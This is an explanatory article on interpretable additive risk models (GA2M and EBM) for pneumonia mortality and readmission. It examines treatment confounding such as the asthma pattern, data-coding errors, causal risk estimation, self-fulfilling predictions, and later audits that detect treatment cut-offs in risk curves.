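It is less certain that the program picks the right pairs. In a test on 10,000 artificial records with eleven true pairs, FAST ranked ten of them first but placed a false pair above the eleventh. In a harder test with 100 features, it needed about a million records to rank the pairs reasonably well. It can also mistake one strongly correlated feature for another, although the false pair's effect then tends to shrink during the final fitting. The pneumonia model had 46 features and only 9,847 training patients, so one or two of its ten heat maps could easily be spurious.

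### Centring

After fitting, the program centres each term by subtracting the term's average over the training patients and adding that average to the baseline. In the made-up example, the asthma term is −0.75 for the 100 asthmatic patients and +0.06 for the other 900 before centring, so its average over all 1,000 is −0.02. Centring changes the two values to −0.73 and +0.08 and lowers the baseline by 0.02.

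Centring matters because deleting an uncentred term could badly bias the predictions. Without centring, the model could make the same predictions from a baseline of 5%, with an asthma term of zero for asthmatic patients and +0.81 for everyone else. Deleting that term would give all 1,000 patients a risk of 5%, half the true average. Deleting the centred term would give everyone 9.8%. The result isn't exactly 10% because centring preserves the average score, and equal changes in the score don't produce equal changes in probability. Caruana and colleagues say that anyone can remove a centred term without biasing the predictions, which is very nearly right for a term of this size.

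### The method as software

Most people who use this method today use the explainable boosting machine. *EBM Internals*, part of the InterpretML software documentation, shows that the values in each of the model's lookup tables are identical to the heights on the corresponding graph, so a reader who has seen all the graphs has seen the whole model.

InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* now lists a default of 14 resampled models, compared with 100 in 2015, and up to 50,000 rounds of fitting. For yes-or-no outcomes, the default number of feature pairs is three times the number of features. With that default, the pneumonia data would get 138 heat maps instead of ten, and few doctors would study them all. The documentation suggests considering readability when choosing the number of pairs.

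The program's default fitting order also changed in February 2024. It now favours the features that currently improve the predictions most, instead of visiting them strictly in turn. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* warns that this can improve accuracy but may also change the graphs. Someone who refitted the model to the pneumonia records today could therefore get somewhat different curves, unless they switched the new option off.

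### Accuracy

Caruana and colleagues compared the GA2M with four other kinds of model on pneumonia deaths, and on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These are the AUCs on the test patients:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
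| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The GA2M had the highest AUC for pneumonia, but all five models were within 0.015 of one another. The paper gives no margins of error, but the test set contained fewer than 500 deaths, so a standard formula puts the uncertainty of each AUC at about 0.01. The results are good evidence that the readable model was about as accurate as the two black-box models, but weak evidence that it was more accurate.

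Most of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression came from the curves it fitted to exact values. The logistic regression used ranges that experts had set by hand in the 1990s. When the team gave the GA2M those ranges instead, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The table doesn't include a neural network, the most important comparison for the project's history. In the 1990s, neural networks had an AUC about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these records. The same lead here would put their AUC at about 0.86. If so, the GA2M roughly matched the model the group had refused to use on patients.

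### Patterns that may come from treatment

The paper shows 28 of the pneumonia model's 56 terms, 23 as curves and five as heat maps. Asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain are yes-or-no features, so each of their graphs has only two values. In all three, patients with the condition have the lower risk score.

Caruana and colleagues repeated the 1990s explanation that asthma patients got faster and more intensive care. They suspected that the same was true of patients with chronic lung disease or chest pain. They proposed deleting or redrawing the model's terms for those two conditions if further investigation confirmed this, but the paper reports no such investigation.

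The two new findings are a fairer test of a readable model than the asthma finding, because Caruana knew about the asthma pattern beforehand and would have looked for it. People noticed the new suspicious patterns by going through the graphs. They didn't need a GA2M for that, because a yes-or-no feature has no curve to fit. A logistic regression that included all three features could have shown the same patterns as negative weights.

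Chronic lung disease is similar enough to asthma that the same explanation applies. Patients who have it are likely to notice when their breathing gets worse, and doctors are likely to take it seriously.

The explanation fits chest pain less well, because the feature may not be what its name suggests. It appears in the 2015 paper as "history of chest pain", which sounds like a past problem, perhaps with the heart. In their 1997 list of the same 46 features, Cooper and colleagues called it pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain when breathing in or coughing that is a symptom of the pneumonia itself. Part of the explanation could still be right, since such pain might well bring someone to hospital a day or two earlier. But there is less reason to think doctors treated these patients more aggressively, as they might have treated someone with a known heart condition.

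The 1997 list also suggests an explanation unrelated to care. The database coded missing findings as normal, so someone too ill or confused to describe a pain would probably count as having none, and the "no" group would contain more of the sickest patients. The model has a separate term for confusion and drowsiness, which would account for some of this effect but perhaps not all of it. This kind of pain may also be more common in otherwise healthy people, who survive pneumonia more often.

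The graph looks the same under each of these explanations, but they have different consequences for a doctor deciding whether to send someone home. If chest pain lowered the death rate only because hospitals treated it intensively, the term would be as dangerous as the asthma term. If chest pain marks people who came early or were stronger to begin with, it may be a useful sign that they would also do well at home.

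The asthma graph is also harder to interpret than it looks because another feature counts asthma. The 1997 list contains ten diseases, including asthma, and the number of those diseases each patient has. An asthmatic patient therefore gets one contribution from the asthma term and another from having one more disease in the count. Caruana and colleagues report that the curve for the count is lower for patients with no other disease and rises slowly from one disease to three. For someone whose only other illness is asthma, the count would cancel part of the reduction from the asthma term.

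The records don't determine how to divide the effect between these terms. If someone added 0.1 to each of the ten disease terms for patients with that disease, and lowered the curve for the count by 0.1 per disease, every prediction would stay the same, but asthma would look less protective. Centring doesn't solve this, because both versions can be centred. Measuring how much asthma lowers the predicted risk would require entering the same patient with and without asthma and changing the count accordingly. The paper doesn't report this comparison. The pattern is probably still real, because the rule learner of the 1990s found it by a very different method.

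### Patterns that come from the database

The team found a problem in the data through the graph for heart rate. The risk was high for very slow heart rates, from 10 to 30 beats a minute, and for very fast ones, from 125 to 200. The curve was flat between 40 and 120. When the team checked the records, they found that nobody had a heart rate between 40 and 120 and that 91% of patients had a rate of zero, because the database had stored every normal heart rate as zero.

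The mistake would be harmless as long as everyone who used the model knew about it. But a doctor whose patient has a heart rate of 80 beats per minute would naturally enter 80, and the program would then use a part of the curve that no training patient had influenced. *EBM Internals* shows the same problem in a small example with recorded values of 7, 8 and 9. The program cuts the range at 7.5 and 8.5, but any other cuts between the same pairs of values would have fitted the data equally well. In the heart-rate data, the empty stretch is 80 beats per minute wide and covers nearly all healthy adults. Caruana and colleagues wrote that it wasn't clear what risk they would want the model to predict there.

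Blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, has a similar graph. Most patients had a value of zero, and they had a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues thought zero mostly meant that the level hadn't been measured, and suggested that doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy. If they were right, the model had learned the lower risk from doctors' decisions about whom to test.

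The 1997 list makes this less likely. Cooper and colleagues list any urea level up to 29 as normal, so a zero could also mean a normal result. Urea is a routine hospital test, so many of the zeros were probably normal results, and patients with healthy kidneys have a better chance of surviving pneumonia. The records don't show which zeros were normal results. The 2015 paper also describes levels below 30 as low risk, but if the database turned all of those into zeros, few or no patients had a recorded level between 1 and 29, and the curve in that range has little or no data behind it, as with heart rate.

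Today's EBM software can keep missing values in a separate category, but that would not have helped here because the database had already mixed them with the normal values.

One graph may be mislabelled. Caruana and colleagues report that a diastolic blood pressure between 20 and 50 raises the risk score by as much as a full point. The 1997 list doesn't include diastolic pressure but has systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading, in its place. A diastolic pressure of 50 is somewhat low, while a systolic pressure of 50 is an emergency, so a wrong label could mislead a doctor even if the model is fully readable.

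### Jumps in the curve for age

The team examined age more closely than any other feature. The risk score for age is nearly constant at about −0.27 from 18 to 50. It rises slowly until 66 and then quickly, passing zero at around 70 and reaching 0.20 at 82 and 0.35 at 86. It levels off beyond 90. An 86-year-old therefore scores about 0.62 points higher than a 40-year-old, which multiplies the odds of death by 1.9. In the single-feature curve for temperature, a fever above 41.5°C has a larger effect than this age difference.

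The overall shape is what anyone would expect, but three details are not:

| Detail | Explanations offered by Caruana and colleagues | Error bars |
|---|---|---|
| A small jump at 67 | Retirement at about 65 changes people's activity, insurance and readiness to see a doctor | Fairly narrow |
| Another jump at 86 | Doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump is an artefact of the model | Wider |
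| A drop above 100 | The model fitted noise, or people who live that long are unusually robust | Wide enough to allow for no drop at all |

The drop in predicted risk above age 100 is the easiest to dismiss, because very few patients were over 95 and a handful of survivors could have pulled the curve down. But a hospital that used the model would still give its oldest patients a slightly lower risk because of those few people.

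The jump at 67 has better support in the data, but retirement is only a guess at the cause. Retirement at 65 should produce a change at 65, and the records don't include employment. The model also has curves for 18 numerical features, most with many places where a jump could occur, so a few small jumps could appear by chance even if every true effect were smooth.

The jump at 86 matters most for the safety of the model. If doctors treated people over 85 less actively, some of the recorded deaths reflect that decision. These patients would then look more endangered than their illness alone would make them, which is the opposite of the error in the asthma rule. Caruana and colleagues suggested training the model on other samples to see whether the jump persists. That would help rule out chance, but a jump caused by doctors' habits would also persist if the new samples came from hospitals where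 doctors had the same habits.

The researchers were also surprised that the risk hardly rises after 85. They thought that treatment might work equally well at all ages above 85, that very old patients might be more likely to die of something else, or that the model might have missed a real increase.

### Patterns that fit medical knowledge

Many of the other curves look the way a doctor would expect. The risk rises steeply when a patient breathes more than 28 times a minute or has a temperature above 40.5°C. It also rises when more than 40% of certain white blood cells are immature, which suggests a bacterial infection. Cancer raises the risk considerably, either because the disease or its treatment weakens patients, or because people in the last stages of cancer often get pneumonia.

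The heat map for age and cancer is more surprising. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest and declines with age. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to differences between childhood and adult cancers, since an 18-year-old with cancer may have had it for years without a cure. The explanation is plausible, but the risk estimates for young people with cancer must be based on few cases (the paper doesn't give the number), because most pneumonia patients were between 60 and 90.

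The team could think of at least one plausible reason for almost every odd pattern in the model. This is both a strength and a weakness of reading graphs, because an expert who can explain anything may also explain away a mistake or find meaning in noise. Caruana and colleagues recognized this problem, writing that it was not yet clear whether some details came from chance, correlated features, unmeasured factors or a true effect, and that the graphs mainly raise questions for further analysis.

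Readers can't check the other half of the model because the paper leaves out those 28 terms, including the curve for wheezing. Wheezing is a common sign of asthma, so its curve could carry part of the same dangerous pattern.

### A model with more than 4,000 terms

The paper's second model predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, as 8.91% of those in the data did. Hospitals in the United States pay a penalty if too many of their patients come back. The team trained the model on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 from 2013. Each patient had 3,956 features, including test results, drugs, summaries of doctors' notes and earlier stays. Fitting ten resampled versions of the model took two to three days on ten computers.

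The finished GA2M had 3,956 curves and 500 heat maps, for a total of 4,456 terms. It was as accurate as the boosted trees. For each of three patients, the team showed only the six terms that raised the risk most.

The first patient had a 93% probability of returning. The four largest of the six terms were for previous hospital stays, including 19 in the past year and 4 in the past three months. The other two were for large amounts of an antibiotic and of a heart drug. The second patient also had a probability of about 93%, but all six terms were for drugs, several of them used in chemotherapy. The third patient had an ordinary risk of 8.7%, and none of the six terms added more than 0.07.

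These lists are easy to understand, but they explain less of the predictions than they seem to. For each of the two high-risk patients, the six terms add about 1.5 points to the risk score. Raising the risk from the average rate to 93% requires almost 5 points, so more than two thirds of the increase comes from terms that the paper doesn't show. Caruana and colleagues say that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient. A doctor could perhaps look through 100 terms for an unusual case, but could hardly do so for every patient on a ward.

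The lists are also a poor way to find rules like the one about asthma. They show the terms that raise a patient's risk the most, but the asthma term lowers it. A term that wrongly lowers the predicted risk would be at the very bottom, among thousands of others. Someone looking for such errors would have to start at that end and examine patients with many different conditions to find the rare ones.

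The team found one such pattern. A few recent outpatient visits raised a patient's predicted risk of returning to hospital, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many of the patients with this many visits came in once or twice a week for dialysis, a treatment that replaces the work of the kidneys. Caruana and colleagues explained that this regular care kept them from needing to be admitted. If a hospital gave these patients less attention because of their low scores, it could remove the care that had kept the scores low.

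The effect of age on the risk score depends on what the model predicts. Old age adds as much as 0.35 in the pneumonia model but no more than about 0.03 in the readmission model, partly because the thousands of other features there describe each patient's illness more precisely. Newborns have a score of −0.04 in the readmission model, and infants between 3 and 15 months have a slightly raised one. A birth at the hospital counted as a first admission, so most of the newborns were healthy babies going home, while the older infants had been in hospital because they were ill.

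## Why did asthma appear to lower the risk of death?

Asthmatic patients in the pneumonia records died less often than other patients, and the models of the 1990s and 2015 reproduced that pattern. The project's doctors thought better care was the reason. If so, the models made no statistical mistake in associating asthma, a dangerous illness, with a lower risk of death.

### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 asthmatic patients and 1,000 others are in hospital with pneumonia. Without intensive care, 20% of the asthmatic patients and 12% of the others would die. With it, 6% and 5% would die, so asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous under either kind of care. The doctors know this, so they send 90% of the asthmatic patients to intensive care but only 10% of the others. For simplicity, assume they choose at random within each group.

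| | Asthmatic patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 54 of 900 die (6%) | 5 of 100 die (5%) |
| Ordinary ward | 20 of 100 die (20%) | 108 of 900 die (12%) |
| Everyone | 74 of 1,000 die (7.4%) | 113 of 1,000 die (11.3%) |

If the records don't show who received intensive care, a model can learn only from the bottom row. The risk score is ln(0.074 / 0.926) = −2.53 for asthmatic patients and ln(0.113 / 0.887) = −2.06 for the others, so a correct model learns a score of about −0.47 for asthma. Among patients who received the same care, the difference is positive, at +0.61 on the ordinary ward and +0.19 in intensive care.

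This distortion is treatment confounding, meaning that the recorded outcomes reflect the treatment as well as the illness. Epidemiologists use "confounder" more narrowly, for a common cause of two things. They would call intensive care a mediator here, because asthma leads to intensive care, which improves survival. In a study of how well intensive care works, asthma would be a confounder in their sense, because it affects both who receives that care and who dies.

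More records would not remove the distortion, only make the estimate of −0.47 more precise. But the distortion does require a large difference in care. If the other numbers stayed the same, asthma would look protective only if more than 62% of asthmatic patients received intensive care.

### Two questions about risk

An insurer might want to know how many asthmatic patients with pneumonia will die next year if hospitals keep treating them as before. The model's estimate of this risk under usual care, 74 in 1,000, is correct.

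A doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic patient needs to know the probability that the patient will die if sent home. If the death rate at home is the same as on the ordinary ward, that probability is 20%, and the model's 7.4% is far too low. A hospital that sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 10% would send home the asthmatic patients and admit the others. Deaths among the 1,000 asthmatic patients would then rise from 74 to about 200.

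Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, use the pneumonia project to illustrate this mistake. They add that a high risk under usual care is also hard to act on, because the model has not estimated what would happen under the more aggressive treatment that such a risk may seem to call for.

They find the same weakness in QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. It estimates the risk of heart disease and stroke over ten years. Its developers ignored that some people in their records started taking statins during those years. Someone may therefore get a low score because similar people later took statins, so a low score doesn't mean that the person would be safe without them.

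### Did asthmatic patients get more intensive care?

Caruana and colleagues did not report how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care. Other studies of hospital patients give some idea of whether people with asthma die less often and whether they go to intensive care more often.

*Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014) covers 4,079 pneumonia patients in Spain over twelve years. The 139 with asthma had about the same mortality as the rest and needed mechanical ventilation about as often. But they were nine years younger on average and had milder pneumonia on arrival, so one might have expected fewer of them to die. The group is also so small that chance could easily hide a difference of several percentage points in mortality. If 10% died, for example, that would be about 14 deaths.

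A much larger American study found a strong pattern like the one in the pneumonia records. *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality* (Zein, Love and Erzurum, 2017) used a national sample of more than seven million hospital stays a year to study patients with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections. It adjusted for age, sex, race, local income, hospital location and other illnesses. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that, across the three infections, asthmatic patients had 0.41 times the odds of dying in hospital that other patients had. That corresponds to a risk score of −0.89, almost twice the effect in the invented example.

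This result supports the link between asthma and a lower risk of death more than it supports the usual explanation for it. Doctors might rush an asthmatic patient with pneumonia to intensive care because they fear for the patient's breathing, but they have less reason to do so for a skin infection. Zein and colleagues suggested instead that the overactive immune response in asthma may help the body clear bacteria. Record-keeping could also contribute, if hospital staff are less likely to list asthma when a patient has many other, more serious diagnoses.

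*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers 2,469 intensive care patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. Of the 17 who were having an asthma attack, six (35%) died. Because all the patients received intensive care, access to it can't explain the lower death rate among those with stable asthma. But doctors may have sent patients with asthma there sooner, when they were less ill.

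Two studies provide evidence about admission to intensive care. *Impact of Asthma on the Severity of Serious Pneumococcal Disease* (Dhillon, Yawn and colleagues, 2011) covers residents of Rochester, Minnesota, who became seriously ill between 1964 and 1983 from a bacterium that often causes pneumonia. Patients with and without asthma did not differ significantly in how often they went to intensive care. Only 11 patients had asthma, so the study could have missed a moderate difference, but it would probably have detected one as large as 90% against 10% admitted.

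The other study, *Differences between asthmatics and nonasthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues, 2013), analysed 1,520 patients from 75 British hospitals during the 2009–2010 pandemic. An outcome was classed as severe if the patient died or needed intensive or high-dependency care. Severe outcomes occurred in 11.2% of the 385 asthmatic patients and 19.8% of the others. If doctors had routinely sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, the rate should have been higher among them than among the others. Most patients in the study were young and only about 17% had pneumonia, so the result may not apply to older people with pneumonia.

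Asthmatic patients in hospital with an infection therefore seem to die less often, at least in some settings. None of these studies supports the claim that they usually went straight to intensive care. This could still be true of the American hospitals that supplied the 1987 and 1988 pneumonia records, but the evidence is a recollection of what doctors said at a meeting.

### Other explanations

If the asthmatic patients were younger, age could have produced the asthma rule without any difference in care, since younger patients are less likely to die. Age is a weaker explanation for the GA2M's asthma term, because that model has a separate curve for age. In the influenza study, adjusting for age only changed the odds ratio for a severe outcome from 0.51 to 0.49. A review of Spanish COVID-19 studies, *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, reports lower mortality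 with asthma among patients aged 60 or over but no clear difference among younger ones. Smoking is harder to rule out, because it was not among the 46 features in the pneumonia records. In the study by Terraneo and colleagues, 15% of the asthmatic patients smoked, compared with 25% of the others.

Many people with asthma regularly inhale steroids, which reduce inflammation in the airways. In the influenza study, 53% of the asthmatic patients used them, compared with 4.5% of the others. Adjusting for steroid use raised the odds ratio from 0.51 to 0.63, so steroids might account for part of the difference. Asthmatic patients who used them had severe outcomes about half as often as those who did not (7.4% against 15.4%), even though the users were more likely to arrive in severe respiratory distress. But Terraneo and colleagues found that long-term use made no difference to the outcomes of asthmatic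 patients with pneumonia.

People with asthma may also seek help sooner, as Caruana suggested in 2017. In Myles and colleagues' study, 66% of asthmatic patients arrived within four days of their first symptoms, compared with 53% of the others, although the median delay was two days in both groups. The odds ratio was 0.64 after adjustment for arrival within four days, and 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 1.17) after adjustment for both arrival and inhaled steroids. This interval includes both no remaining difference and a large one, so it does not establish Myles and colleagues' conclusion that the two factors explained the association. *Asthma in older people hospitalized with influenza in Spain* found lower mortality among asthmatic patients even though they had been ill for longer before admission, which is evidence against earlier arrival as the explanation.

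Admission decisions can create the pattern even when everyone gets the same care. Suppose that 100 people with asthma and 100 without it catch pneumonia, and 6 in each group will die. If doctors admit everyone with asthma but only the sickest 50 of the others, including the 6 who will die, the death rate among hospital patients will be 6% for those with asthma and 12% for the rest. Something like this could happen, because people with asthma are admitted more often. In *Asthma and treatment with inhaled corticosteroids*, a study of about 7,300 adults, 4.4% of those with asthma went to hospital with pneumonia over about ten years, compared with 1.4% of the others. Doctors may admit people with asthma when they are less ill, or people with asthma may get pneumonia more often. The Spanish patients with asthma had milder pneumonia, but those in the British influenza study had more trouble breathing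 than the other patients.

The diagnosis or the record may also be wrong. A doctor may mistake an asthma attack for pneumonia, and an attack often responds well to treatment. In the pneumonia database, a patient too ill to give a medical history could appear to have no asthma. Some asthmatic patients who died would then be counted as not having asthma.

These explanations have different consequences for a patient whom a doctor sends home:

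| Explanation | Would the lower risk persist at home? |
|---|---|
| Intensive care | No |
| Earlier arrival | Mostly, if the patient also started treatment early at home |
| Inhaled steroids | Yes, if the patient kept taking them |
| A stronger immune response | Probably |
| Admission of milder cases | Only for mild cases |
| Asthma attacks mistaken for pneumonia | Only if the patient could treat the attack at home |
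| Asthma missing from the records of very ill patients | No, because the lower risk was never real |

Several of these explanations may be true at once. Following the rule would be safe only if the harmless ones accounted for nearly all of the difference in death rates, and no one could tell that from the pneumonia records. The researchers therefore had good reason to treat the rule as dangerous, even if the intensive care explanation was wrong.

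### Estimating the risk under a stated treatment

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) write Y for the outcome that occurred and Y_t for the outcome a patient would have under treatment t. An ordinary risk model estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of death for patients with features X, whatever care they received. Deciding whether to admit a patient requires P(Y_home = 1 | X), the probability that a patient with those features would die if sent home.

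In the invented example, the ordinary risk is an average of the risks under the two treatments, weighted by how often doctors used each one:

7.4% = 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 20%

Nobody can calculate the 20% from the 7.4% alone. The simplest way to find it would be a trial that randomly assigned asthmatic patients to each treatment. The groups would then be alike apart from their treatment, and an ordinary model trained on each group would give the right answer. But van Geloven and colleagues point out that most trials are small and have strict entry rules. In the study by Terraneo and colleagues, 3.4% of patients had asthma. At that rate, only about eight of the 224 patients in the Spanish trial of home treatment would have had it.

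Without a trial, researchers can try to get the same answer from ordinary records:

1. They define the treatments and the moment of the decision, such as home or hospital when the patient reaches the emergency department.
2. For each past patient, they collect the features known at that moment, the treatment the doctor chose, and the outcome.
3. They also collect anything else that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's chance of dying.
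4. They fit a model that includes the treatment and lets its effect differ between kinds of patient.
5. For a new patient, they calculate the risk once for each treatment.

An alternative to the fourth step is to give more weight to patients who received a treatment that was unusual for people like them. In the invented example, each asthmatic patient on the ordinary ward would count as ten, because only one in ten went there. The 20 deaths among 100 patients would then stand for 200 among 1,000.

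Adding treatment as an input to an ordinary model does not solve this problem. Van Geloven and colleagues show this with the PREDICT equations, which estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease and were built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. In one example, a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets has an estimated five-year risk of 11%. If only her tablet use is changed to "no", the estimate falls to 8%. The tablets are unlikely to be harmful. Doctors probably prescribed them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk and was not in the model. Training a model only on people who took no tablets would give the same misleading 8%.

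The calculation works only if the features account for every important reason why treated and untreated patients differ in risk. Suppose that the 100 asthmatic patients on the ordinary ward had been the mildest cases, and only 2 of them died. A model with features for asthma and treatment but not severity would predict that asthmatic patients have a 2% risk without intensive care. The other 900 might have had a 22% risk without it, which would keep the average at 20%. Researchers can't tell from the records whether such a reason is missing, so they have to ask the doctors how they decided who received intensive care.

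The features must also not be consequences of the treatment. In a study of more than 17 million British adults, smokers appeared less likely than non-smokers to die of COVID-19. Van Geloven and colleagues think this was probably because the model also included lung disease, which smoking can cause. They say French policymakers nearly left smokers out of measures to protect vulnerable people because of this result. The pneumonia records had a similar weakness, because treatment could already have changed some of the measurements taken in the first 48 hours in hospital.

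Finally, the way patients entered the records must not create a false link between treatment and outcome. The treatment must also be specific enough for a doctor to carry out. "Hospital care" could mean anything from a night's observation to a ventilator, and these may carry very different risks.

Researchers can sometimes take a treatment's effect from trials and build it into a risk model. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes models of this general kind, applied to the records of 4 million people in the UK. One of them gave inconsistent estimates of the effect of blood pressure drugs when patients made repeat visits. A newer model corrected this and ranked patients about as well. But the method assumes that researchers already know which factors affect which others, and this is uncertain for asthma and pneumonia.

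### When nearly everyone received the treatment

Even knowing all the doctors' reasons doesn't help if they always made the same choice. Every kind of patient must have had some chance of receiving each treatment, a requirement statisticians call positivity. In the invented example, 100 of the 1,000 asthmatic patients went without intensive care, and 20 of them died. The 95% confidence interval for the risk of death without intensive care runs from about 12% to 28%. If only 10 had gone without it and 2 had died, the interval would run from about 3% to 56%. If all 1,000 had received intensive care, the records would not show how asthmatic patients fare without it.

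If all the asthmatic patients went to intensive care, a model could still estimate their risk without it by assuming that intensive care lowers everyone's risk score by the same amount. Suppose it lowers the other patients' scores by 0.95. The model would add 0.95 back to the asthmatic patients' score and predict a 14% risk of death without intensive care, when the true risk is 20%. The error comes from assuming that intensive care works equally well for everyone, and the data can't reveal it because they include no asthmatic patients who went without intensive care.

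The pneumonia records had this problem for every patient, since all had been in hospital. The problem is common. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used data only from patients who had received ECMO, yet the main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

Testing the model on held-out data doesn't solve this, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patients if they had stayed at home. Testing a prediction of what would happen under a given treatment therefore requires the same assumptions as making the prediction.

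### Predictions that change their own accuracy

Once doctors start using a model, it can change the outcomes it predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it to choose treatments. Such a model can look successful while harming patients.

Their example is a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with terminal cancer. It trains a model to predict who will live for at least six months, and reserves the treatment for those with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it. They now die even sooner, which fits the model's prediction and raises its AUC. In the researchers' simulations with one yes-or-no feature, such harmful models arose under quite ordinary conditions, and the AUC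 could rise by more than 0.1.

The GA2M's jump in risk at age 86 may have arisen because doctors treated very old patients less actively. If so, a hospital short of intensive care beds might use the prediction as a reason to give those patients even less treatment, and more of them would die.

Calibration is no safer as a check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it can't have improved their decisions. Either the doctors treated everyone as before, or the changes they made to treatment didn't affect outcomes. A fall in accuracy may be a good sign, because a model that correctly identifies patients in danger will seem to have overestimated their risk if treatment then saves them.

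The asthma rule would have been harmful but not self-fulfilling. If the hospital in the invented example sent its asthmatic patients home, they would die at a higher rate than the other patients, despite their lower predicted risk. The AUC of a model that used only asthma would fall from 0.56 to 0.42. But if 34 in every 1,000 patients had asthma, about the share that Terraneo and colleagues found, the AUC would fall by only 0.02. A hospital could easily attribute that drop to chance, even though deaths among its asthmatic patients had nearly tripled.

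Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend tracking treatments and patient outcomes as well as accuracy. They think the best test is a trial that randomises doctors or hospitals, like the Canadian trial of the Pneumonia Severity Index. Where such a trial is impractical or unethical, *From algorithms to action* (2022) recommends models that predict the risk under each treatment. Hospitals can also compare outcomes for preselected groups of patients before and after adopting a model, but this would reveal the harm to asthmatic patients only if they were one of those groups.

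## What have later audits of clinical additive models found?

Since 2015, several teams have fitted additive models to other hospitals' records and examined the curves. Some audited their models, checking the terms for errors and trying to explain or remove what they found. Others only presented a few curves as findings about a disease. The audits found more patterns that probably came from treatment, some of them in records that, unlike the pneumonia data, list the treatments patients received. They also found errors in the data. None of the papers reports that doctors later used the model in care.

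### How a treatment cut-off changes a risk curve

Doctors often start a treatment when a test result passes a round number, because such rules are easy to remember and apply. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) showed how these cut-offs can visibly affect a risk curve.

To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose a patient's risk of death without treatment is 5% when a blood test reads 1, and rises by 5 percentage points with each further point. With treatment, which has dangers of its own, the risk is 12% whatever the reading. Treatment therefore helps everyone with a reading above 2.4, but doctors start it only above 4.

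| Reading | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Recorded risk, strict cut-off | Recorded risk, loose cut-off (share treated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% | 5% | 5% (none) |
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 10% | 10% (none) |
| 3 | 15% | 12% | 15% | 14.3% (25%) |
| 4 | 20% | 12% | 20% | 16% (50%) |
| 5 | 25% | 12% | 12% | 13.3% (90%) |
| 6 | 30% | 12% | 12% | 12% (all) |

With a strict cut-off, the recorded risk climbs to 20% and then drops to 12%. Patients with a reading of 5 appear safer than patients with a reading of 3, although they are sicker. If doctors use the cut-off only as a loose guide, the sudden drop becomes a hump. In both cases, some patients die because treatment starts too late. The recorded risk can also jump upward, for instance if doctors stop offering a useful treatment above a certain age.

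A sharp drop is better evidence of a treatment effect than the asthma pattern was. Patients just below and just above the cut-off are almost equally ill, so the difference in their care is a likely reason for a large difference in deaths. But the curve doesn't show where the cut-off should be. With a strict rule, the records contain no treated patients below 4, so nobody could learn from them whether treatment would help at 3 or do harm at 2. This positivity problem also affects estimates of how asthmatic patients would fare at home.

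### An automatic search for jumps and humps

Lengerich and colleagues fitted EBMs to predict death in four datasets: the pneumonia data from 1987 and 1988, and three versions of MIMIC, a public database of patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. From MIMIC they used only patients admitted to intensive care, which left 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays in the three versions. The models were about as accurate as neural networks and boosted trees.

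The team searched the curves with two statistical tests. To test for a jump, the program replaces the part of the curve around a given value with a straight line between the neighbouring points. It then compares how well the two versions fit the recorded deaths:

T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃)

Here Y stands for the recorded outcomes, X for the patients' features, f for the original curve and f̃ for the straightened one. A large T means a sudden change fits the records much better than a gradual one. The other test detects places where a curve stops rising and starts to fall. It doesn't flag valleys, because many measurements have a healthy range in the middle and a higher risk on either side. As in 2015, the error bars came from 100 resampled versions of each model.

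### New figures for the pneumonia records

The 2025 paper quantifies the patterns that Caruana and colleagues found in 2015. The odds of death were about 20% lower for patients with asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease, and more than 30% lower for those with chest pain. The patterns did not depend on the type of model, which supports the 1990s group's suspicion about its neural network.

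A 20% reduction in the odds lowers the risk score by 0.22. For a patient whose predicted risk would otherwise be 10%, having asthma would lower it to 8.2%, which by itself would change few decisions about admission. The larger danger is that the patient's actual risk at home could be far higher than either figure.

The search also found new patterns in these records. Creatinine, a waste product, builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, yet the predicted risk fell when creatinine rose above 5 mg/dL. Lengerich and colleagues attribute this to aggressive treatment and warn that a program relying on this pattern could give such patients lower priority.

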